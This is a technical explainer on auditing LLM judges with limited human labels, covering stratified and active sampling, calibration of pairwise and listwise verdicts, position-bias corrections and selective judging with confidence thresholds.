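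The largest disagreements are the most useful place to look for serious errors, but they misrepresent how often the model is right overall. When each pair has only one human label, the largest disagreements tend to be those where that label is wrong, so the panel will side with the model more often than it would on a typical disagreement. The random sample corrects for this. Pairs on which the model and the teachers agreed are also needed, since both may have made the same mistake.

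Typing out the essays removes the effect of handwriting. To measure that effect, half the panel can read the originals while the other half reads typed copies. If the two halves choose differently, the school has to decide whether its human reference should represent judgments of the originals or of the typed copies. Some pairs will divide the panel evenly. These may be close calls or reflect differences in what people value, so the auditor should not count them as errors by either side.

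## Choosing which items people should label

Auditors who can collect only a few human labels can choose items at random or focus on those the model seems most likely to get wrong. Focusing on likely errors finds more of them, but it can give a badly wrong estimate of the model's error rate.

Take an invented example. A judge and a second model each choose the better essay in 1,000 pairs. They agree on 800 pairs and disagree on 200. The judge is wrong on 5% of the agreed pairs and on 40% of the disputed ones, so its true error rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 12%. The auditor doesn't know these rates and can afford 100 human labels. (Assume for now that every label is correct.)

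In 100 randomly drawn pairs, the auditor finds about 12 errors. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100), or 3.2 percentage points.

If the auditor uses all 100 labels on disputed pairs, they will find about 40 errors. This is useful for learning what the errors look like, but the raw error rate of 40% is more than three times the true rate. Labelling the other 100 disputed pairs would still give a rate of about 40%.

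### Splitting the labels between groups

Stratified sampling avoids this mistake. The auditor divides the pairs into groups, samples at random within each group, and weights each group's result by its size:

estimated error rate = Σ W_h p_h, with standard error √(Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h).

Here W_h is the share of all pairs that belong to group h, p_h is the error rate in that group, and n_h is the number of labels spent on it. The split with the smallest standard error is known as Neyman allocation:

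n_h = n × W_h S_h / Σ W_k S_k, where S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)).

A group gets more labels if it is large or if its error rate is close to 50%, where each label is hardest to predict. In the example, W × S is 0.8 × 0.218 = 0.174 for the agreed pairs and 0.2 × 0.490 = 0.098 for the disputed ones, so the best split is about 64 and 36. The table compares this split with other ways of allocating 100 labels. The last column shows how many labels on randomly chosen pairs would give the same precision.

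| Labels on agreed pairs | Labels on disputed pairs | Standard error | Equivalent random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left to chance | left to chance | 3.2 points | 100 |
| 80 | 20 | 2.9 points | 123 |
| 64 | 36 | 2.7 points | 142 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.8 points | 132 |
| 20 | 80 | 4.0 points | 64 |
| 4 | 96 | 8.8 points | 14 |

The best split is as useful as having about 42% more labels. Any split between 80/20 and 50/50 does nearly as well, so the auditor needs only a rough guess at the error rates. Heavy targeting is worse than no targeting because it leaves too few labels to measure the error rate of the agreed pairs, which make up four fifths of the total.

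A small pilot can supply the rough guess, but the auditor shouldn't follow it blindly. A pilot of 20 agreed pairs has a 36% chance of containing no errors, in which case the formula would set S to zero for the agreed pairs and allocate no labels to them.

Weighting each label by one over its chance of selection makes the same correction one label at a time. With the 64/36 split, an agreed pair has an 8% chance of selection (64/800) and a weight of 12.5, while a disputed pair has an 18% chance and a weight of 5.56. On average, the sample contains 3.2 errors among agreed pairs and 14.4 among disputed ones. The raw error rate is 17.6%, but the weighted count is 3.2 × 12.5 + 14.4 × 5.56, or 120 errors in 1,000 pairs, which gives the correct rate of 12%.

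The tests for bias also need these inverse-probability weights. Without them, a sign test or regression on a targeted sample describes only that sample, not the whole set of pairs.

### Errors that both models make

In the example, both models are wrong on 40 of the agreed pairs. These are a third of the judge's errors, and labeling more disputed pairs can't reveal them. Weighting can't help either, because each pair's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, which is zero for agreed pairs. From the disputed pairs alone, the auditor can conclude only that the overall error rate is between 8%, if the models were right every time they agreed, and 88%, if they were wrong every time. Kohli's nine judges did share errors.

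Labelling only the pairs on which two models disagree can reverse the apparent direction of a bias. Suppose the judge favours long essays and the second model favours them more strongly. They will often both choose the long essay, so much of the judge's length bias will be in pairs where they agree. When they disagree, the second model will usually have chosen the long essay and the judge the short one. Most of the judge's errors on those pairs could then favour short essays, and an auditor who labelled only those pairs would conclude that the judge is biased towards short essays.

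Every pair therefore needs some chance of selection, including pairs on which all the models agree and report high confidence.

### A separate chance for every item

Two groups are a crude summary of where a judge is likely to err. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each item its own chance of selection, which is higher where a model is less certain. To estimate an average over n items, such as an error rate, the auditor calculates

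estimate = (1/n) Σ [fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ].

Yᵢ is the value a human label would give item i, fᵢ is a model's prediction of that value, and πᵢ is the item's chance of being selected for labelling. ξᵢ is 1 if a person labels the item and 0 otherwise. An unlabelled item contributes only its prediction. For a labelled item, the formula adds the prediction's error, Yᵢ − fᵢ, divided by πᵢ to account for similar items that nobody labelled. Because ξᵢ/πᵢ averages 1, the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. Prediction-powered inference, in its basic form, is the case in which every item has the same chance of selection.

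Poor predictions do make the estimate less precise. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give its variance as

(1/n) × [variance of Y + average of (Y − f)² × (1/π − 1)].

The best selection probability π is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error, √E[(Y − f)²]. If f is 0.05 for agreed essay pairs and 0.40 for disputed ones, the selection probabilities are 8% and 18%, the same as under Neyman allocation.

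If an auditor draws each item independently, the number of labels varies. In the essay example, they could plan for 100 labels and easily end up with 85 or 115. Drawing a fixed number from each of a few groups keeps the total fixed and is simpler to explain.

### When small probabilities make the estimate unstable

The variance formula also shows how targeting can make the estimate less precise. If the auditor gives an item a tiny chance of selection because the model looks certain, but the model is wrong, both (Y − f)² and 1/π are large.

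The last row of the table is an example. Suppose the auditor relies on a model's confidence and labels only four of the 800 agreed pairs. Each label then stands for 200 pairs. In about four audits out of five, the auditor finds no error among the four and estimates an overall error rate near 8%. In most of the others, the auditor finds one error, which adds 20 points and brings the estimate to about 28%. The estimates average 12%, but almost none of them are close to that.

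Li and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They used a survey taken after the 2020 US election to estimate how many people approved of Joe Biden's political messaging, with a model predicting each person's answer. When they trained the model on little data, its uncertainty estimates were poor, and active sampling gave a less precise result than uniform sampling with the same number of labels. They also used GPT-4o's stated confidence to guide sampling in three text-labelling tasks: political leaning, politeness and misinformation. The model was often overconfident, which made some texts very unlikely to be selected, and the confidence intervals were often wide.

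Their remedy is to move the selection chances part of the way back towards uniform. A number ρ between 0 (fully targeted) and 1 (uniform) sets how far:

1. Collect some labels at the start and use them to estimate how large the prediction errors are for different kinds of item.
2. For each value of ρ, calculate mixed selection chances. Li and colleagues recommend making them proportional to π^(1−ρ) × u^ρ, where u is the uniform chance.
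3. For each ρ, work out the variance that would result if the error estimates from step 1 were wrong in the most damaging way, within a set limit.
4. Use the ρ with the smallest worst-case variance.

With few starting labels, the method samples almost uniformly, and it relies more on targeted sampling as the error estimates improve. In the experiments, it was essentially never worse than uniform or fully targeted sampling and sometimes better than both. The theoretical guarantee holds only for large samples, and the limit in step 3 still has to be chosen well.

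A small audit can get most of the protection by setting each pair's chance of being labeled to the average of its targeted and uniform chances. In the essay example, this raises the chance for an agreed pair from 0.5% to 5.25%. About 42 labels then go to agreed pairs and 58 to disputed ones, and the standard error falls from 8.8 points to 3.0.

Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, instead fit a smooth curve that converts uncertainty into an item's chance of being selected. Because the curve has only a few parameters, one bad uncertainty score can't produce an extreme weight on its own. Their method also works for some quantities that aren't simple averages, including Kendall's tau.

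### Choosing labels to estimate tau

Tau compares items two at a time, so it needs a weight for each pair. If people score items individually, the auditor can check whether the judge orders a pair correctly only after people have labelled both items. The pair's weight is one divided by the product of the two items' selection chances, so two items with a 5% chance each have a combined weight of 400.

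In *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) reduce the damage from such weights in two ways. They average the targeted chances with the uniform one in a 70:30 ratio, so no item's chance falls below 30% of the uniform rate. They also divide by the sum of the drawn weights instead of the known number of pairs, which introduces a slight bias in small samples but makes the estimate much steadier.

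The best items to label are also different, because a wrong score matters for tau only if it changes how the item compares with others. If a judge gives the best essay 95 when people would give it 85, and no other essay scores above 80, the large error doesn't change the order. Wang and colleagues therefore target items whose human labels would most change how they compare with the rest.

One test of the method used news articles that people had labelled left, centre or right, with GPT-3.5's labels as the model ranking. Tau was between 0.3 and 0.4. Targeted sampling needed about 20% fewer labels than random sampling that ignored the model's predictions, and about 10% fewer than random sampling that used them. So about half of the reduction came from using the predictions, and the rest came from choosing which items to label.

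### How often to pay for a human label

If the supply of items is large, the auditor can choose how many items the judge should evaluate as well as how many people should label. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the most economical share of items to send to people when every item has the same chance:

share = √[(c_judge / c_human) × MSE / (V − MSE)].

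The c terms are the costs of one model judgment and one human label, V is the variance of the human labels, and MSE is the average squared gap between the judge's output and the human label.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor wants to estimate how often people prefer system A to system B. People choose each about half the time, so V is 0.25, and a model judgment costs a hundredth as much as a human label. For plain A-or-B verdicts, MSE is the rate at which the judge and the human label disagree. If they agree on 90% of items, people should label 8% of the items, and if they agree on 80%, people should label 20%. At 75% agreement or below, under the formula, people should label every item and the auditor should ignore the judge, because its verdicts would add more noise than they remove. Converting the verdicts into calibrated probabilities lowers MSE and can make a weaker judge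 worth using.

When some items are harder than others, the best rule is to select each item for human labeling with a probability proportional to the judge's expected error on it, and to have people label every item whose expected error is above a threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this rule on Chatbot Arena contests between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Using settings from contests between other models, it reached a typical error of 5 points at about 40% of the usual cost. However, the expensive labels came from ten judgments by Gemini 1.5 Flash rather than from people, and the cheap ones came from a small Gemma model. Two related models may agree more readily than a model and a person.

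Targeting was only slightly better than the best fixed rate in a test with real human labels of whether answers to questions were correct and supported by a source. The cheap model's uncertainty scores varied little from item to item, so they gave little basis for choosing some items over others. The method also used 200 labels to estimate its settings, which is more than many audits have in total.

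*Large Language Model Hacking* compares sampling strategies on a much larger scale. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and checked whether statistical tests on the results reached the right conclusions. They had between 25 and 1,000 human labels per task and chose the items in three ways:

- At random.
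- By taking the items on which the model stated the lowest confidence.
- By training a second model to predict errors and sampling in proportion to its predictions, with 10% of the sampling uniform.

Which items people labeled made little difference compared with how the researchers used the labels afterwards. Selecting only the least confident items also has a serious drawback, because it leaves every other item with no chance of selection. The corrections that Baumann and colleagues applied require every item to have a known, nonzero chance.

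They measured whether a regression found the right effect, so the result may not carry over fully to estimating a judge's error rate. But the stratified example, the tau experiment and the test with human labels all suggest that targeting tends to save a modest share of the labels, and saves most when the auditor can predict where the judge errs. An auditor without a good predictor loses little by sampling at random.

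### Matching a small sample to the whole

When the budget is only a few dozen labels, a random sample may happen to be unusually easy or unusually hard for the judge. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other models to pick a more typical sample:

1. Have the judge and several other models score every item.
2. Calculate the judge's average correlation with the other models over all the items.
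3. Draw 20 random subsets, each as large as the labelling budget.
4. Calculate the same average correlation within each subset, and keep the subset whose value is closest to the overall one.
5. Have people label that subset, and report the judge's correlation with them.

The method assumes that if a subset misrepresents how well the judge agrees with other models, it will also tend to misrepresent how well the judge agrees with people.

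Unell and colleagues tested five judges on 15 sets of human ratings of stories, summaries and medical text. They used 300 items from each set and budgets of 5 to 50 labels. On average, the method's estimate of the correlation was 18.7% closer to the true value than the estimate from random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. For Kendall's tau, the error fell by 17.9%. The gains were largest at the smallest budgets.

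Metric Match had a lower average error than random selection in 84% of the comparisons, but it beat random selection in only 54% of single trials, so it may not improve the result of any one audit. It seems to help mainly by avoiding the worst samples.

The method's estimates are also no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated samples. If the judge and the other models share a preference for long essays, a subset can be representative of how much they agree with each other but not of how much they agree with people. The usual confidence intervals don't apply because they assume random sampling. The method did worse than random selection where the models' errors predicted the human ones poorly.

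The paper's stratified baseline also did worse than Metric Match, but this is weak evidence about stratified sampling in general, because the baseline took equal numbers of items from each level of the judge's scores and did not reweight them to match their real proportions.

Metric Match is suitable for quickly checking whether a judge is promising enough to audit. A final report on the judge's error rate needs to be based on a sample where each item's chance of being selected is known.

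### When uncertainty comes from people

Sampling rules often have people label the items on which a model is least certain. A model may be uncertain because it can't predict people's opinions, or because it correctly predicts that people are divided. Another label can resolve the first kind of uncertainty but not the second.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two. The judge predicts what share of people would choose each answer, and a regression on existing labels estimates how many human labels that prediction is worth. The method then adds the real labels to the prediction. In an invented example, the judge predicts an even split on two pairs of essays, and each prediction is worth five labels. One pair has ten human labels, split five to five, and the other has none. Both estimates are 50%, so they look equally uncertain. But one more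 label is more useful on the unlabelled pair, where it would move the estimate by 8 points (from 2.5/5 to 3.5/6), than on the labelled pair, where it would move the estimate by only 3 (from 7.5/15 to 8.5/16).

Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, which has 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. The task was the same as in Kohli's study, judging how one sentence relates to another. The method started with between zero and ten labels per item. Lail then used each rule to choose a tenth of the items for further labelling. The table shows how much the new labels reduced the error, which is the gap between the estimated and true shares of people choosing each answer, summed over the chosen items.

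| Items chosen by | Error removed |
| --- | --- |
| Estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing by total uncertainty was no better than choosing at random. Choosing by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error, but choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well (difference 0.7, 95% interval −6.3 to 7.1). The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the items, so the estimate of ignorance depended almost entirely on how many labels each item already had. If every item in an audit starts with the same number of labels, neither rule would have that advantage.

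The evidence for the method is also weaker than it appears in the table, because the 15.0 figure comes from an exploratory comparison. The planned test in Lail used a closely related score, which removed 12.7 units and had no statistically clear advantage over total uncertainty.

A second experiment supports the result on stated confidence. The judge predicted the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no information about the dice, but 15 when it had detailed descriptions and its predictions were almost perfect. Both experiments used a single judge and one prompt design. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found stated confidence fairly well calibrated, but Baumann and colleagues found it poorly calibrated across their 37 tasks. An auditor should check stated confidence against some human labels before using it to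 choose which other items people should label.

### Dividing a labelling budget

An audit needs some labels to estimate how often the judge errs and others to find out what kinds of errors it makes. The numbers below are for a made-up budget of 150 labels on the 1,000 essay pairs.

1. Run the judge and at least one other model on every pair. Group the pairs by whether the models agree and, if the auditor suspects a particular bias, by the feature in question.
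2. Spend 100 labels on estimation. Draw about 60 agreed pairs and 40 disputed ones at random, and record each pair's chance of selection. No pair's chance should fall below half the uniform rate.
3. Spend 30 labels on second opinions. Choose 30 of those 100 pairs at random, and give each to a different person who can't see the first label.
4. Spend the last 20 on hunting for errors. Choose the most suspicious pairs, such as those where the judge contradicts every other model, and ask the raters to explain their choices.
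5. Calculate the error rate from the estimation labels only, with their weights. If the hunt suggests a pattern, test it on the estimation labels or collect new ones.

The auditor must exclude the hunting labels from the error rate because they come from pairs the auditor chose for looking wrong. An auditor who mainly wants to improve the judge's prompt could reasonably do more hunting, and one who only needs a figure for a report could skip it.

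Second labels are worth collecting because an auditor with only one label per pair can't separate the judge's errors from the raters'. When labels are noisy, a second label on the same pair also improves the estimated agreement rate almost as much as a label on a new pair. In the invented case described earlier, the judge sides with the majority on 90% of pairs and each person does so on 75%. The standard error of the agreement rate is 4.6 points if 100 people each label a different pair, and 4.8 points if 50 pairs get two labels each. When people nearly always agree, a second label adds little, so it is better to label new pairs.

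The auditor should also get second opinions on labels that agree with the judge. In the same example, the judge and a single person disagree on 30% of pairs. If a panel re-examined only those pairs and always found the majority view, it would overturn the person's label on 22.5% of all pairs and confirm it on 7.5%. The judge's error rate would appear to be 7.5% instead of 10%, because the panel would not re-examine the 2.5% of pairs on which the judge and the person are both wrong.

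A second or third person should label the pairs that a decision depends on, such as pairs of proposals close to a funder's cut-off. These extra labels should go first to the proposals with the fewest labels so far. If a proposal has ten labels and people are still evenly divided, another label is unlikely to settle the matter, so the funder needs a rule for ties.

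## Calibrating pairwise and listwise judgments

Human labels can show how often a judge errs. They can also show how far to trust each verdict on unlabelled pairs, but for this the auditor needs a probability from the judge. A listwise judgment doesn't supply one. If the judge returns the order A, B, C, the auditor can't tell whether A is far better than B or the judge could barely separate them.

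### Getting probabilities from lists

The simplest remedy is to have the judge rank the same items several times, shuffling them each time. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) defines the judge's preference for item i over item j as the share of rankings that place i above j. If essay A ranks above essay B in 15 of 20 rankings, the preference is 0.75.

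This number measures how steady the judge is, not how often people agree with it.

The Plackett-Luce model turns repeated lists into one score per item. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, it treats a list as a series of choices. The judge picks the top item from the whole set, removes it, picks the next from what remains, and so on. Each item's chance of being picked is proportional to exp(score), so with the items numbered in the order of the list,

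P(list) = Π exp(s_k) / (exp(s_k) + exp(s_k+1) + … + exp(s_n)), with the product running over every place k.

The Bradley-Terry formula still gives the chance that one item ranks above another, whatever else is on the list.

If the judge gives proposals A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, A's chance of coming first is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.67. B then beats C with probability 0.73, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. If people agree with the judge on neighbouring pairs only 62% of the time, the scores should be divided by about 2, because the log odds of 0.62 are about 0.5, half the gap between neighbouring scores.

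| Prediction | Scores 2, 1, 0 | Scores 1, 0.5, 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A beats B (and B beats C) | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| A beats C | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| A comes first | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| The full order is A, B, C | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The probability of a full order falls quickly as the list gets longer. For ten items spaced one point apart, it is about 2% with the original scores and less than 0.1% with the halved scores. For a long list, it is more useful to report the probabilities for the pairs that matter, such as those around a funder's cut-off.

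### Fitting the scale to human labels

Retraining the judge on human preferences might also improve its probabilities, but *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) points out that a team would have to repeat the training whenever the rubric, the subject or the underlying model changed. Calibration leaves the judge alone and adjusts only its output:

1. Collect human labels on pairs with small, medium and large score gaps. Pairs with almost equal scores are little help in finding the scale, because every scale predicts about 50% for them.
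2. Group the pairs by predicted probability. For each group, plot the prediction against the share of pairs on which people agreed with the judge. If the points lie below the diagonal, the judge is overconfident.
3. Fit a temperature, which is a single number T that divides every score gap, or a curve that never falls as the gap grows.
4. Test the result on labels that played no part in the fit. Ideally these labels involve different items as well as different pairs.

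With a temperature, the predicted chance that people prefer item i to item j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/T)).

The best temperature T is the one that makes the human labels most probable. The table gives invented results for a judge whose best T is 2.

| Score gap | Predicted agreement | Observed agreement | Prediction after dividing by 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
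| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the temperature. With 100 labels, all on pairs two points apart, an estimate of 2 has a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 3.6.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) fitted temperatures for eight open-weight judges. Each judge scored about 25,000 Chatbot Arena contests among 55 systems, marking every answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria. The score gap was the difference between the two answers' marks, averaged over the criteria. When the judge and the human voter both picked a winner, they agreed in 53% of contests with the smallest gaps and 85% of those with gaps above 4. Without calibration, the formula predicts at least 98% agreement for gaps above 4. The best temperatures ranged from 1.7 to 2.8. For one judge, Qwen3-32B, calibration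 reduced the average difference between predicted and observed agreement from 0.14 to 0.03.

Kargi and Salinas then fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to the calibrated probabilities instead of wins and losses, so that a narrow win by 9 to 8 counted for less than a clear one by 8 to 2. They tested each system with a temperature fitted to contests that didn't involve it. The average error fell from 46 to 18 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For an even match, an error of 46 points would give a predicted win rate of 57%, and an error of 18 points would give 53%. Before calibration, the ratings had exaggerated the gap between strong and weak systems, which is the over-decisiveness that *JuStRank* also found.

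Temperature scaling has only one parameter and can't fix every kind of miscalibration. Platt scaling adds a constant, which helps if the errors favour one side, such as whichever answer the judge saw first. Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing step function. In a comparison on combined verdicts from several judges, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found Platt scaling the most robust default. Isotonic regression overfitted when many pairs shared the same few scores, and temperature scaling alone could not correct errors that favoured one side. An auditor with a hundred labels should therefore start with a method that has one or two parameters. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) had 330 expert-panel scores and fitted a separate step function for each judge and each type of score. The judges had scored more strictly than the panel, so calibration raised their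 scores, but it also compressed them into a narrower range below the maximum of 5.

Having a second person label the same pairs can help show whether a calibrated probability of 62% reflects divided opinion or a judge that is often wrong. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two researchers each labelled the same 204 comparisons. They agreed on 55% of those hardest for GPT-6 Luna and on 82% of those where it gave its highest probability, 0.9. Two people who each independently chose the favourite with probability 0.9 would also agree 82% of the time, so Luna's confidence was a good guide to how divided these two were. However, they were the paper's own authors, not the kinds of student whose preferences the judge was meant to predict.

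### Why rescaling leaves the order alone

Dividing all the scores by the same temperature, or passing them through a single rising curve, cannot move one item past another, though a curve with flat steps can turn neighbouring scores into ties. If a judge gives a long essay 3 and a short one 2, and people prefer the short one, no temperature will put the short essay ahead. Calibration can at most bring the judge's probability that the long essay is better close to 50%. It can still help the auditor judge how far to trust the ranking.

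Kargi and Salinas's results fit this. Their calibration cut the errors in strength by 39% to 73%, but Spearman's rho with the human ranking changed by no more than 0.012 for any judge. Rho could change slightly because they rescaled individual contests before combining them, which hurts a system with many narrow wins more than one with a few large wins.

A calibration plot can also look good even when the judge is biased. Suppose people agree with 70% of the verdicts that a judge makes with 70% confidence. They might still agree with 80% of them when the judge prefers the shorter essay and only 60% when it prefers the longer one. An auditor who suspects a length bias should draw a separate plot for each case. Correcting the scores for length, as Bridge does, can change the order because the correction differs between items. The order can also change when an auditor combines several judges.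 *Who can we trust?* (2026) tests a method that fits a separate temperature for each judge and each quality being judged, so an overconfident judge has less influence on the combined ranking.

### Position bias and its remedies

Auditors can measure position bias without any human labels. For pairs, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a term b to the Bradley-Terry model:

log odds that the judge prefers i = sᵢ − sⱼ + b if i comes first, or sᵢ − sⱼ − b if it comes second.

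In a hypothetical example, a judge prefers A to B 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, is the preference for A, and half their difference, 0.49, is the position bias. Without the bias, the judge would prefer A 71% of the time. Showing pairs in both orders is the simplest way to separate the two effects. When Cai and colleagues swapped the order in only 5% of comparisons, a method that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while the one that included position bias stayed stable.

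Position bias can also be stronger on some pairs than on others. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 judges and found that the bias varied by judge and task and depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers, so an estimate of b from easy pairs may be wrong for close ones.

Lists have many more possible orders than pairs. Bito and colleagues had three small open models rank 25 films or books for each user, with 20 different shuffles of the same list. The models' output involved no random sampling, so any change in the ranking came from the shuffle. The team measured consistency in three ways:

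- Pairwise instability is how much the preference between two items changes as they move between regions of the prompt, such as the beginning, middle and end.
- Global inconsistency is the share of pairwise preferences that contradict the single order that fits all the lists best.
- Output consistency is the average Kendall's tau between the lists.

The table shows the range over the three models and two collections.

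| Method | Model runs per ranking | Tau between lists | Preferences against the best order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 1 | 0.58 to 0.70 | 10% to 14% |
| Combine three shuffled runs | 3 | 0.72 to 0.80 | 7% to 9% |
| Pick the best item, remove it, reshuffle, repeat | 25 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 6% to 8% |
| Correct for position with STELLA | up to 10 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 33% to 39% |

STELLA estimates how a model's top choice depends on input position and corrects for it. In the setting where Bito and colleagues plotted the results, it evened out how often items from each input position reached the top five. It also placed relevant items in the top five more often than any other method. Yet its lists hardly agreed with each other when the input was shuffled. A ranker that chose at random would also treat every position alike, so even treatment doesn't guarantee consistency. STELLA uses only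 the top item from each run, which may be why the rest of its order is so unstable. An auditor should therefore check both which positions do best and whether whole lists agree across shuffles.

Shuffling costs extra runs. Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Emptiness*, reduce the cost to one additional run, in which the model ranks a list of empty documents. Any preference among them must come from position, and the method subtracts it:

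corrected score = P(document) − α × (P(same position when empty) − 1/number of documents).

The weight α is larger when the model is less certain. Suppose the model gives the first of five documents a 45% chance of being best and the third 35%. When all five documents are empty, it gives the first position 40% and the third 10%, whereas an unbiased model would give each 20%. With α set to 1, correcting for this bias lowers the first document's score to 25% and raises the third's to 45%, so the third ranks first.

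On ten search collections, this raised the average nDCG@10 of a very small model (Qwen3-0.6B) by five or six points out of 100. It did about as well as combining ten shuffled runs. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained about two points on specialised collections and almost nothing on general web search, where two of the five results got slightly worse. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

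Developers can instead reduce the bias during training. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, measured how often a model moved documents from each input position to each output position. In training, they gave common moves less weight and rare ones more, and rotated the documents so that each appeared in many positions. On shuffled lists from ten search collections, average nDCG@10 rose from 49.8 to 52.0. Either change alone raised it to 51.9. The retrained model did slightly worse than the other models when the relevant document was among the first three or four, where their bias had helped them. Combining shuffled runs still improved the retrained model, but by less than before.

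A judge with less position bias does not necessarily agree more with people. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that choose a score from a list of described options, such as 1 to 5. On the two datasets with human ratings, Gemma-3-27B chose whichever option came last in 29% to 31% of cases. Each option came last equally often, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the last one in 20% of cases. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no position bias. The team averaged each judge's scores over ten orders in which every score appeared equally often in every position, and compared the result with ten runs in one fixed order.

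Balancing raised the correlation with human ratings by about 0.08 for GPT-OSS-20B. For GPT-OSS-120B the gain was about 0.02, and it was not statistically clear on one of the two collections. Xu and colleagues conclude that balancing improves human agreement only for judges with a strong bias. Random orders worked as well as exactly balanced ones, and three to five orders gave most of the benefit.

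Switching from the fixed order to the balanced set still changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only reflect ties, since a judge that gives whole-number marks to four answers will often give two of them the same mark. But the changes occurred even with the nearly neutral judge, so an auditor should check whether the same answer wins after reordering before relying on the result.

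### Leaving uncertain pairs to people

Calibrated confidence also makes it possible to divide the work. In selective judging, the model decides only the pairs on which its confidence is above a threshold, and people decide the rest. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the threshold with human labels:

1. Calculate the judge's confidence on every labelled pair.
2. Start with a very high threshold. Among the pairs above it, count how often the judge disagrees with the majority of people.
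3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop when the limit exceeds the rate that the auditor is willing to accept. Use the last threshold that passed.

The auditor chooses the acceptable disagreement rate α and the risk δ that the procedure fails. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(judge agrees with people, given that the judge decides) ≥ 1 − α.

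The guarantee assumes that the labelled pairs are a random sample from the same population as the future ones. New essay questions or a different group of pupils could break that assumption. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applied them to answers from others, and the method still met its target in more than 90% of trials. That result is encouraging for a change of chatbots, but the guarantee doesn't cover such a change.

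With α and δ both at 10%, a threshold passes if the judge makes no errors on 22 labelled pairs above it, one error on 38, or two on 52. An observed error rate just below 10% isn't enough in a small sample. Jung and colleagues showed this on a collection of summaries, using 500 labels and a target of 90% agreement. When they chose the threshold from GPT-4's observed error rate alone, the judge met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 trials. When they used the confidence limit and had cheaper models pass uncertain pairs to GPT-4, the models met the target in 90.8% of trials and decided 56% of the pairs.

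The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leaves more work for people. GPT-4's stated confidence was far too high. Jung and colleagues got better results by giving the model examples of several people's choices and averaging its predictions over them, which cut the average calibration error on one dataset from 0.22 to 0.10.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a less demanding rule. They show each pair in both orders, average the two probabilities, and treat a pair as more uncertain the closer the average is to 50%. They then choose the lowest confidence threshold that satisfies

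(errors above the threshold + 1) / pairs above the threshold ≤ α.

With α at 10%, ten pairs with no errors are enough, as are 20 with one error or 30 with two. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so the threshold from any one sample may do worse. The guarantee also assumes that the labelled and future pairs are exchangeable, meaning that only chance determines which pairs have labels.

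That assumption is not sufficient, because the rule also depends on a confidence measure that separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Suppose a judge is wrong on 12% of pairs regardless of its confidence. There is a 28% chance that its ten most confident verdicts in the calibration sample are all correct, which is enough to pass, but its error rate on the pairs it goes on to decide will still be 12%. Jung and colleagues' method limits the probability of such lucky passes to δ.

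Badshah and colleagues set each threshold using 1,000 labels, and their judges' confidence was informative. With a 10% limit on errors, error rates averaged 9.7% to 9.9%. The four judges, all older open models, decided 25% to 54% of pairs on MT-Bench and 43% to 58% on Chatbot Arena. The researchers removed ties, so these figures don't cover pairs on which people have no preference.

Both guarantees describe an average over all the pairs the judge decides. A judge can meet a 90% target overall and still be wrong on a third of its confident verdicts about short essays, if those are a small share of the total. The auditor can check this by calculating the error rate separately for each kind of item, but that takes more labels.

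Selective judging also saves little human labeling in a small project. If people label 500 of 1,000 pairs to set the threshold and the judge can decide 56% of the rest, people still have to label 720 pairs in total. With 10,000 pairs and the same 500 used to set the threshold, they would label about 4,700.

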